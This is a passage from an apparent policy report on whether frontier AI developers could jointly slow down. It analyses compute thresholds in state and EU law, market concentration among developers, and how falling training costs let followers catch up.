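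The break-even formula for films also gives a rough idea of how much such a refusal would achieve. If a developer loses access to a share r of its planned computing power, a training run of the same size takes about 1/(1 − r) times as long, so losing 80 percent would extend a three-month run to fifteen months. An unsealed film lost revenue from the theatres that refused it, but the developer might still finish its model. More efficient training methods would shorten the delay, and a newcomer that started from an open-weight model would need much less computing power.

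Finance is probably the weakest chokepoint. A frontier developer may need billions of dollars, so a group of large investors could make safety rules a condition of funding. But a developer can also get money from investors in many countries, from governments or from its own sales, and an investor who expects the fastest developer to win has a reason to pay for speed. Insurance might work better where a developer cannot operate without it, as nuclear operators found, but a developer can generally train a model without insuring against the harm it might cause.

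The AI equivalent of a specialist comics shop would be a data centre that the large cloud companies don't control, with chips from a supplier that had not joined the arrangement. Huawei already sells AI chips in China. Even if they are slower than Nvidia's, a developer can partly compensate by using more of them, so American suppliers cannot assume that every developer they refuse will have to stop.

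## Which developers count as frontier developers

An agreement among frontier developers needs a list of who they are, and the length of that list depends on the training compute threshold used. By about mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, had identified 33 published models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. They came from twelve developers, including the oil company Aramco and the chip maker Nvidia. Only xAI and Anthropic had models estimated above 10^26, one each, and the Anthropic estimate was speculative. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore cut the list from twelve developers to two, although OpenAI and Google may also have qualified, because Epoch could not estimate the training compute of several of their models.

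The right definition of a frontier developer depends on what it is used for. A merger authority needs to know whose products compete, while developers planning to slow down need to know who could make their restraint pointless.

### The price test

Competition authorities use a thought experiment to decide which products share a market. They suppose that one company sold every product in a group, such as the most capable AI models. If that company could profitably raise prices by a small amount, typically 5 percent, the group is a market. If too many customers would switch to something else, the authorities add the closest substitute and repeat the test.

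Let m be the supplier's margin, the share of the price left after the cost of serving a customer, and let x be the price rise. If the supplier loses a share L of its sales, its profit changes from m to (1 − L)(m + x) for each unit it used to sell. The price rise pays as long as

L ≤ x/(m + x).

With a margin of 45 percent and a price rise of 5 percent, the supplier can lose up to 10 percent of its sales without reducing its profit. Suppose that 30 percent of sales are for routine work, such as summarising documents, and that half of those would go to a cheaper, weaker model. The supplier would lose 15 percent of its sales, so the weaker model belongs in the market. Customers who need the best model available, perhaps to find security flaws in software, might be far less likely to switch. If suppliers can charge those customers a separate price, an authority can define a narrower market for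 them. Many AI products are free, and for those the authority can consider a small fall in quality instead of a price rise.

### A parallel test for restraint

A similar test for collective restraint is to find the smallest set of developers whose joint delay would postpone a given capability by a given time. This test is original to this report and modelled on the price test. No authority uses it, and its inputs are guesses.

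Suppose each developer would reach the capability in a certain month if nobody held back. If a group of developers waits, the capability arrives when the fastest developer outside the group reaches it. To delay it by T months, the group must therefore include every developer that would otherwise reach it less than T months after the leader.

Suppose five developers would reach a capability in months 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14. If only the leader waits, the capability arrives two months late. A six-month delay requires the first three developers to wait, and a one-year delay requires the first four. A delay of several years might also require waiting by developers that do not exist yet. The test identifies who would have to wait, but not whether waiting would be in their interest.

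Arrival dates would also change once some developers held back. A follower that learns from the leaders' published models would slow down with them, so a smaller group might be enough. But an outsider might speed up if it attracted the leaders' customers and staff during the pause.

The test also requires defining when a capability arrives. This is when the system first runs inside the company if the danger is that it escapes its developer's control, or when outsiders get access if the danger is criminal use.

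### Four hard cases

Under the price test, a developer that gives away a cheap open-weight model about six months behind the leaders probably competes with them for routine work but not for the most demanding customers. The leaders could agree to wait three months without including this developer, but they would need it to join an agreement to wait a year, unless its progress depends on copying them.

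The second case is a company with huge computing power and a mediocre model. Few customers would switch to that model, so the company is barely in the market for leading models today. However, American merger authorities also count firms that could enter quickly without large costs they couldn't recover, and a company that already owns the chips might qualify. Whether an agreement on restraint has to include the company depends on how long it would need to catch up. If it could do so in eight months by hiring better researchers, a one-year agreement would have to include it. Its computing power alone doesn't show that it could catch up that quickly, because the mediocre model suggests that it lacks something else.

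If a laboratory keeps its best model internal, customers cannot switch to that model, so the price test excludes it, however capable it is. This laboratory may be the most important one to include in an agreement to prevent loss of control, but it already does what an agreement to prevent misuse by customers would require, provided that nobody steals the model.

Finally, a chip maker that signs a safety accord is not necessarily a developer. A customer who needs a language model cannot buy a chip instead, and a company that only makes chips has no model of its own to delay. As a chokepoint, it could delay other companies by withholding chips, but counting its signature as a developer's would overstate how many developers had agreed to wait. Nvidia is less clear-cut because it also trains models, including Nemotron-4 340B, which is on Epoch's list at about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

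### The boundaries in law

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the main laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

This threshold poorly matches the set of developers that would need to join a pause. Epoch's list of models above it includes models from Aramco and Inflection, a start-up whose founders left for Microsoft in 2024. The list includes no model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reproduced OpenAI's approach to training models that reason before they answer. Epoch also found 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

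California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. A California Assembly committee noted that the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million, one of several changes made to answer opponents.

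The revenue test creates a gap for a laboratory that keeps its model internal. If the laboratory has no sales and no wealthy parent company, it does not have to publish a plan or report on internal use, even if its model is far above the compute threshold. It must publish a basic transparency report only once it makes the model available to others. Until then, its main duty is to report serious safety incidents.

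New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This would have included some low-cost followers of the frontier developers. The final version instead uses California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it also uses California's revenue threshold and exempts universities doing academic research.

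New York will also publish a list of the large developers that register. Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must sign up by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The list will provide an official count, though perhaps an incomplete one, because the penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

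Illinois uses the same two thresholds and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The three state laws therefore cover nearly the same companies. They apply to developers anywhere whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That could include a Chinese developer, although a state might struggle to collect a penalty from one.

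New York's law does not cover companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A cloud provider could therefore supply every frontier developer without counting as one under the law.

The table checks the four hard cases against these laws and against a proposal to regulate companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI.

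| Case | EU | California, New York and Illinois | Spending proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap open-weight model six months behind | Covered if training exceeded 10^25 operations | Covered if its developer used more than 10^26; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Probably missed |
| Huge computing power, mediocre model | Covered if training exceeded 10^25 | Covered if training exceeded 10^26 | Covered if enough of the spending goes on advanced AI |
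| Best model kept internal | Mainly covered once the model is on the European market | Covered above 10^26, but lightly if revenue is low | Covered if spending is high enough |
| Chip maker that signs an accord | Covered only if it trains a large enough model | Covered only if it trains a large enough model | Covered only if it spends enough on developing models |

California's legislators acknowledged the first gap, writing in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might in future pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

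### Why a fixed compute threshold takes in more developers

A fixed threshold covers more developers each year because more of them can afford a training run of that size. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, noted that no model had yet crossed the federal reporting threshold, which was also 10^26 operations. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's dataset to cross it.

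Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how quickly others will follow. The researchers projected the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, hardware performance per dollar and training time. They then used the pattern since 2010 to estimate how many notable models developers would release and how far below the largest run those models would fall. Their median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is about 60 if investment stalls and about 500 if it booms and spreads across more developers.

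The frontier moves much faster than most laws change. In the median forecast, the computing power of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. A threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a tenth of the largest run after about 18 months and a hundredth after three years. Epoch expects that by 2030 only 11 new models a year will use more than a tenth of the largest run's computing power, so most of the 200 or more covered models would be far behind the frontier. Raising the threshold to 10^27 operations would delay the growth in the number of covered models by about a year.

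These forecasts are for models, and there will be fewer developers than models. The 33 models on Epoch's earlier list came from twelve developers, or nearly three models each. At that ratio, 200 models would mean about 70 developers, but this is probably too high because active developers keep adding models to the total. The forecast number of models may also be too high. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26, although its summary is not a full count and developers publish few details of their training.

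A moving boundary avoids this growth. In its database, Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. Because this boundary always selects five models, it can't be used to tell whether more developers are becoming capable of dangerous work. The five models might also come from only two companies.

California instead requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the definitions so that they cover developers who are actually at the frontier. An earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but under the final law only the legislature can change it.

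### Regulating by company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose making the company rather than the model the trigger for regulation. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

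Their main argument is that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power while working on a question. The much smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computing power used to produce artificial training data, or used in a failed run that a developer restarts. Developers could exploit these counting rules to stay just under the threshold.

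A compute threshold could still count OpenAI as a frontier developer even if it missed o1-mini, because OpenAI also trains large models. The threshold is more likely to miss a company that makes only small, efficient models, but a $1 billion spending test would probably miss that company too.

Spending has practical advantages as a trigger. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models and are easier for legislators to follow. A high threshold also spares start-ups. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the line, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also think this would be obvious among so few firms.

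They take a second objection more seriously, that dangerous capabilities might spread to many developers behind the frontier. They reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they don't have a very good answer for the other developers.

That omission matters more for an agreement to slow down than for a disclosure law. Rules requiring the biggest spenders to reveal their risks are useful even if they don't cover smaller developers. A short pause may also need only the biggest spenders, if nobody else is close behind. But a developer that spends far less than $1 billion could cause a pause of a year or more to fail, and the spending test would not have identified it as a company that needed to agree.

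## How concentrated frontier AI development is

In late 2026 there were anywhere from two to more than a dozen frontier developers, depending on the measure. Anthropic and OpenAI stood out by revenue. Three to five developers led in capability, with several others about six months behind. Much of the computing power belonged to a partly different set of companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

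### Developers close to the lead

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a developer three months behind the leader would trail by about 4 points, one six months behind by 7 or 8, and one a year behind by about 15.

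Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe the market for frontier systems as having "three, maybe three and a half" players, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the three and xAI as the half. They add that Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, among others, consistently offer models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. This gives a rough count of three or four developers at the frontier, if that means within three months of the leader, and at least seven within about six months.

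The leading group differs in other rankings. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Meta, which Goldstein and Salib had placed among the followers, was the third-ranked laboratory, and adding it to their list of leaders makes five companies.

The best evidence of how many developers are within a year of the frontier is older. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counts 14 companies whose models had passed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. GPT-4 had topped the ECI until February of that year, so these companies were at most about eight months behind the frontier. The comparison is loose because the article relies on popular benchmarks rather than the ECI. Still, it is plausible that a dozen or more developers are within a year of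 the frontier in 2026, unless rising costs have since forced many of them out.

The three-month count is the least certain because it depends on small differences in score. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so a new test result can slightly change an old model's score. Developers can also tune a model to particular tests or publish only flattering results, though Epoch partly corrects for selective reporting by running its own tests. Public rankings leave out unreleased models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose launch OpenAI cancelled in autumn 2026 after deciding that the model did not meet safety standards.

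### Revenue and the HHI

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because it had to file accounts for its initial public offering in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Its run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, reached $81 billion on 31 October, according to the filing as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It had been $71 billion a month earlier.

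The latest OpenAI figures come from unnamed people. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to a person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to people cited in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

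Investors had earlier believed that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that they reached this figure by taking an estimate of $40 billion in August and applying the 70 percent revenue growth they had heard about. They had also wrongly assumed that OpenAI calculates annualised revenue as Anthropic does. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Quarterly revenue is a safer basis for comparison, although the two companies have historically calculated that differently too.

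On the quarterly figures, Anthropic has 63 percent of the pair's combined revenue and OpenAI has 37 percent. If they were the whole market, the HHI would be about 5,330. But Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories also earn money from AI, and Google and Meta use their models inside other products, which makes their AI revenue hard to isolate. If the other developers together have a share f of the market, the HHI is

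5,330 × (1 − f)² + the sum of the others' squared percentage shares.

The table gives the result for three values of f, all of them assumptions.

| Other developers' combined share | HHI if they are all tiny | HHI if they are four equal firms | HHI if they are one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,330 | 5,330 | 5,330 |
| 20% | 3,410 | 3,510 | 3,810 |
| 40% | 1,920 | 2,320 | 3,520 |

A plausible range for the HHI is therefore about 1,900 to 5,300. Even the lowest figure in the table is above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. The HHI would fall below that threshold only if the other developers were numerous and together held more than 42 percent of the market.

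The $20 billion error in OpenAI's revenue changes the HHI by only 150 points, whereas the other developers' share, for which revenue figures are missing, could change it by thousands. With run rates of $71 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of September, the two-firm HHI is 5,150. With the mistaken $70 billion for OpenAI, it is 5,000, the lowest value possible for two firms.

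Which firms are counted as separate can matter just as much. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, report that in 2023 OpenAI's ChatGPT took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Counting the three firms separately gives an HHI of at least 2,470. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and combining those two firms raises the HHI to at least 4,810. The combined figure is more relevant to restraint, because OpenAI could have held back the model behind both firms' products.

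Anthropic was one of the "others" in that market, with revenue of $41 million in 2023, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Its revenue reached $4.58 billion in 2025 and then passed OpenAI's. The HHI may be no higher now than in 2023, but it does not measure which firm is largest.

### Computing power and capital

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX own many of the largest clusters of AI chips. Anthropic, the developer with the most reported revenue, gets most of its computing capacity from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026). Google and SpaceX are also Anthropic's rivals, because Google makes the Gemini models and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, makes xAI's Grok models.

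Anthropic's named contracts with seven suppliers total roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). They include up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Anthropic's total purchase commitments and leases come to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is nearly nine-tenths of Anthropic's October revenue run rate. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion by the end of the decade, or 15 times its annualised revenue.

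These commitments could make restraint expensive. Customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause in training, but a developer would still owe money for capacity it had ordered in expectation of growth. It might try to renegotiate or rent out the capacity, perhaps to a competitor that had not paused.

Suppliers also own parts of the developers. When Anthropic went public, it arranged to sell another $26 billion of shares to business partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* also lists AMD and the chip manufacturer TSMC among Anthropic's investors. Microsoft therefore has a financial interest in both revenue leaders, and Google has one in Anthropic as well as its own laboratory, so counting developers overstates the number of independent interests.

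The suppliers' power over Anthropic probably comes more from their contracts than from their shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N stock, which generally has no voting rights. The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust chooses a majority of the board.

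Chip supply was more concentrated than any of the markets for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. That share alone gives an HHI of 9,604. The estimate overstates Nvidia's dominance of AI computing because it leaves out the different type of AI chip that Google designs. Goldstein and Salib see Google's chips as a challenge to what had been a near-monopoly.

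The two revenue leaders look more evenly matched by valuation. Anthropic's share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar securities, and OpenAI's latest funding valued it at $1.25 trillion. Valuations are a poor measure of present strength, though, because they depend on guesses about future profits. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at only $150 billion.

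### Economies of scale and scope

Korinek and Vipra argue that the market for frontier AI models will tend to concentrate because a model costs a great deal to train and much less to run. If training costs F, running the model costs c per unit of output, and the developer sells q units, its average cost is F/q + c. A developer with more customers therefore has a lower average cost, because it spreads the training cost over more sales.

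A developer's average cost falls as it sells more, because it spreads the cost of developing a model over more tokens (word fragments). One estimate puts the cost of developing Google's first Gemini model at $630 million. OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens produced by GPT-4, which was probably close to the running cost. A developer with both of these costs would have an average cost of about $0.093 per 1,000 tokens if it sold 10 trillion tokens, and about $0.036 if it sold 100 trillion. A rival with a tenth of the sales would therefore have an average cost 2.6 times as high.

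Economies of scope add to this advantage. Adapting one model to edit text, plan holidays, check code and give health advice costs a developer much less than training a separate model for each. A company that serves only one of these uses must recover its training costs from a smaller market. Korinek and Vipra also note that researchers can predict how much a model will improve with more computing power, which makes very large investments less risky.

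The later article from INET, which summarises another paper by Korinek and Vipra, describes several ways an early lead could grow. A popular model attracts users whose data help to improve it, and those users may not want the trouble of switching. Leading companies can also secure scarce chips and researchers. Most important for restraint, a developer might use its AI to build the next model faster and pull far ahead of its rivals.

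The same article reports fierce competition in 2024, with prices near the cost of running the models. This can be consistent with the theory. If two developers sell nearly identical models, each can gain customers by undercutting the other until the price no longer covers any of the training cost. One of them may then have to leave the market, unless investors keep paying its losses or its model becomes distinctive enough to sell at a higher price.

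Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A firm with secure control of a market would normally do better, but a firm investing to gain such control might have the same results. Anthropic's results therefore do not show whether the market is becoming more or less concentrated.

The number of developers the market can support depends on whether revenue grows faster than training costs. Korinek and Vipra report that the cost of training the most advanced models had risen about 3.1-fold a year. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose more than fivefold, from about $5 billion to $27 billion. If costs kept rising at their earlier rate, the market could support more developers at the end of that year than at the start. It could support fewer if training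 costs kept rising while revenue stalled, as OpenAI's did in October and November.

Goldstein and Salib reject the idea that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. One of their arguments is that user data have become less important since late 2024. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A newcomer can build such environments without millions of users. This weakens the argument that user data favor a monopoly, but a leading developer might still gain an advantage by using its own AI to speed up its research.

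OpenAI's autumn slowdown is some evidence against customer lock-in. People who described it to the Wall Street Journal blamed it largely on the weak reception of one model, GPT-6.2. If customers were locked in, one disappointing release should have mattered less. But OpenAI kept its existing revenue, so the episode shows only that it had trouble adding more.

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in September 2026 that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. He cited revenue, benchmark scores and a claimed AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and expected others to find it hard to catch up. His view fits the revenue figures best. It is less reliable as a forecast, because Meta has risen to third place and Google and SpaceX have large resources. An agreement between only two developers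 would depend on that forecast being right.

### Stable members, changing leaders

The companies at the frontier can stay the same while their order keeps changing. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, and OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at just over three months. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Both this article and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) track individual models, so some of the changes may be a company replacing its own leading model.

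Membership of the leading group has been steadier, at least at the top. In February 2024 Korinek and Vipra listed seven leading laboratories and their scores on a test of general knowledge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were level at about 90 percent, and the other five scored between 77 and 82 percent. Anthropic ranked sixth, shortly before its Claude 3 Opus took the lead on the ECI. Four of the seven, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Alibaba, are also among the developers that Goldstein and Salib named two years later. The later list includes Meta, xAI and DeepSeek but not Mistral, Inflection or 01.AI.

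When the same few companies stay at the frontier, they are more likely to deal with each other repeatedly, which lets them enforce an agreement. Frequent lead changes also help, because a company that falls behind can hope to recover. By the earlier calculation, four equal companies cannot sustain an agreement once a company that cheats has a one-in-four chance of winning permanently. The record since 2024 suggests the chance has been lower, but AI that greatly speeds up AI research could raise it.

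Close competition also discourages a leader from pausing releases alone. Half of the leading models lost first place within about seven weeks, so a company that stopped releasing models for three months could expect a rival to pass it during the pause.

Because developers change rank quickly, it is also hard to agree on when a freeze on capabilities should start. If the freeze starts today, the current leader keeps its place, and a rival with a better model due next month loses its chance to take the lead. The rival would prefer to start the freeze after its own launch, but by then another company may have a model nearly ready. A rule that bound each developer once it reached the same capability level would not favour whoever led on the day of signing. Developers might accept such a rule more readily if they could not predict which of them would reach that level first.

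## Falling training costs and the number of developers that can follow

A freeze among today's leaders lasts only until another developer reaches the level at which they stopped. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so developers with less money could reach that level as time passes. Cheaper training also benefits the leaders, however.

### Two effects of cheaper training

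Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a fixed capability costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. For example, the cost of training a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model over time, so the leaders can also advance. Both effects arise because chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations.

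In their model, three developers with large, medium and small budgets become more efficient at the same rate. The richest reaches a new capability first. By the time the poorest reaches it, the richest can do things that neither of the others can. The number of developers with a given capability therefore grows, even if the number at the frontier does not.

Leading developers have also increased their training budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

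Later work mostly supports this account. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its dataset. Algorithmic improvements shared by all developers contributed a factor of only 7.5. Better methods mattered most below the frontier, where they let developers fit existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models.

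The leaders' advantage may not last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so models with small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that some measures guarantee this result. Accuracy on a test, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent, so a follower that keeps improving must close the gap. For safety, a model's absolute capability often matters more than the gap, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if a better one exists.

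### How long an entrant has to wait

Suppose a capability costs $500 million today and an entrant can spend $5 million. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, the entrant can afford the capability once the cost has fallen 100-fold, which takes

t = ln(100)/ln(g) years.

The table applies this formula to four published estimates of g. It also shows how long an entrant with $50 million would have to wait and what the capability would cost after six months.

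| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Wait with $5 million | Wait with $50 million | Cost after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | $289 million |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | $204 million |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years | $125 million |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | $65 million |

The leader keeps advancing while the entrant catches up. If g is 6 and the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, then after 2.6 years the leader uses about 63 times as much compute, and each operation achieves as much as 100 did before. Its newest training run is equivalent to about 6,000 of its original run, which the entrant has only just matched.

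The formula leaves out falling hardware prices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year as it did the year before. Including this shortens the longest wait in the table from 4.2 years to 3.4.

### Why the efficiency estimates differ

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Drawing on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, the researchers found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it excludes improvements in later stages, such as training models to reason before they answer.

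The estimate of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They model a system's capability C as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is its training compute, k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about 6.

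The result is sensitive to k. When k is low, extra compute explains less of the improvement in AI, so better methods must explain more of it. Only three families of Meta's Llama models were available for estimating k. The first two imply yearly gains of 5x and 4x, but Llama 3.1 implies 20x. Across the three families, the plausible range runs from 1x, which means no gain, to 50x.

The two highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI estimated how quickly the minimum computing power needed to train a model to reach each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Much of the difference comes from one score, for which the computing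 power needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that score, the weighted average is about 25-fold.

A critic commenting on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that even the lower figure may be too high, because newer models may be better tuned to the tests. Reasoning models also use more computing power each time they answer, so their training compute understates how much computing power they need. But the critic agreed that 3× per year was too low, and predicted that the training compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

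The estimates also measure different things. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models because they were studying the gains that better methods bring to the most capable models, while MIRI included them because it was studying how cheaply anyone could match an existing model. MIRI's estimate is more relevant to an entrant, but its rate depends partly on having stronger models to learn from. If the leaders stopped developing models or withheld them, a lower rate would probably be more realistic.

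A small developer may also gain less than the average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that this change saves more computing power in larger training runs. In the experiments, the modern design needed 6.3 times less computing power than the old one at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny by current standards, and the pattern may not continue at frontier scale.

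Not every developer has access to the best methods either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that the compute needed for a given capability varied by up to 61-fold because of developers' own techniques. If g is 6, a developer with the worst techniques would need about 2.3 years of general progress to catch up.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that the yearly gain is a factor of about 10, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. At a factor of 10, the entrant with $5 million waits two years, but across that range the wait runs from 1.2 to 6.6 years. Developers can't tell from such an uncertain estimate how long a pause could last.

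### How far behind open-weight models are

Measuring how far followers trail avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

The delay in months and the difference in points do not match exactly, since the frontier usually takes more than six months to gain 8 points. The two averages may disagree because the best score rises in jumps. Goldstein and Salib's rough figure of six months is therefore compatible with Epoch's data.

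The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. A four-month average could therefore understate how long restraint would delay AI-enabled hacking. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

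Public tests may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. But the private tests could exaggerate the gap, because testers often access open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

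These lags show how quickly well-funded followers can catch up, but they also matter for developers with little money. Once a richer follower publishes its model, the entrant with $5 million can download it instead of waiting two years to train its own. How soon the entrant can obtain a capability therefore depends on the best-funded developer willing to publish, as well as on how fast training costs fall.

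### Whether training costs keep followers out

In a 2026 Minnesota Law Review essay, Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are no barrier to a developer willing to be slightly behind, because training the world's best model is very expensive but training an equally good one six months later is cheap.

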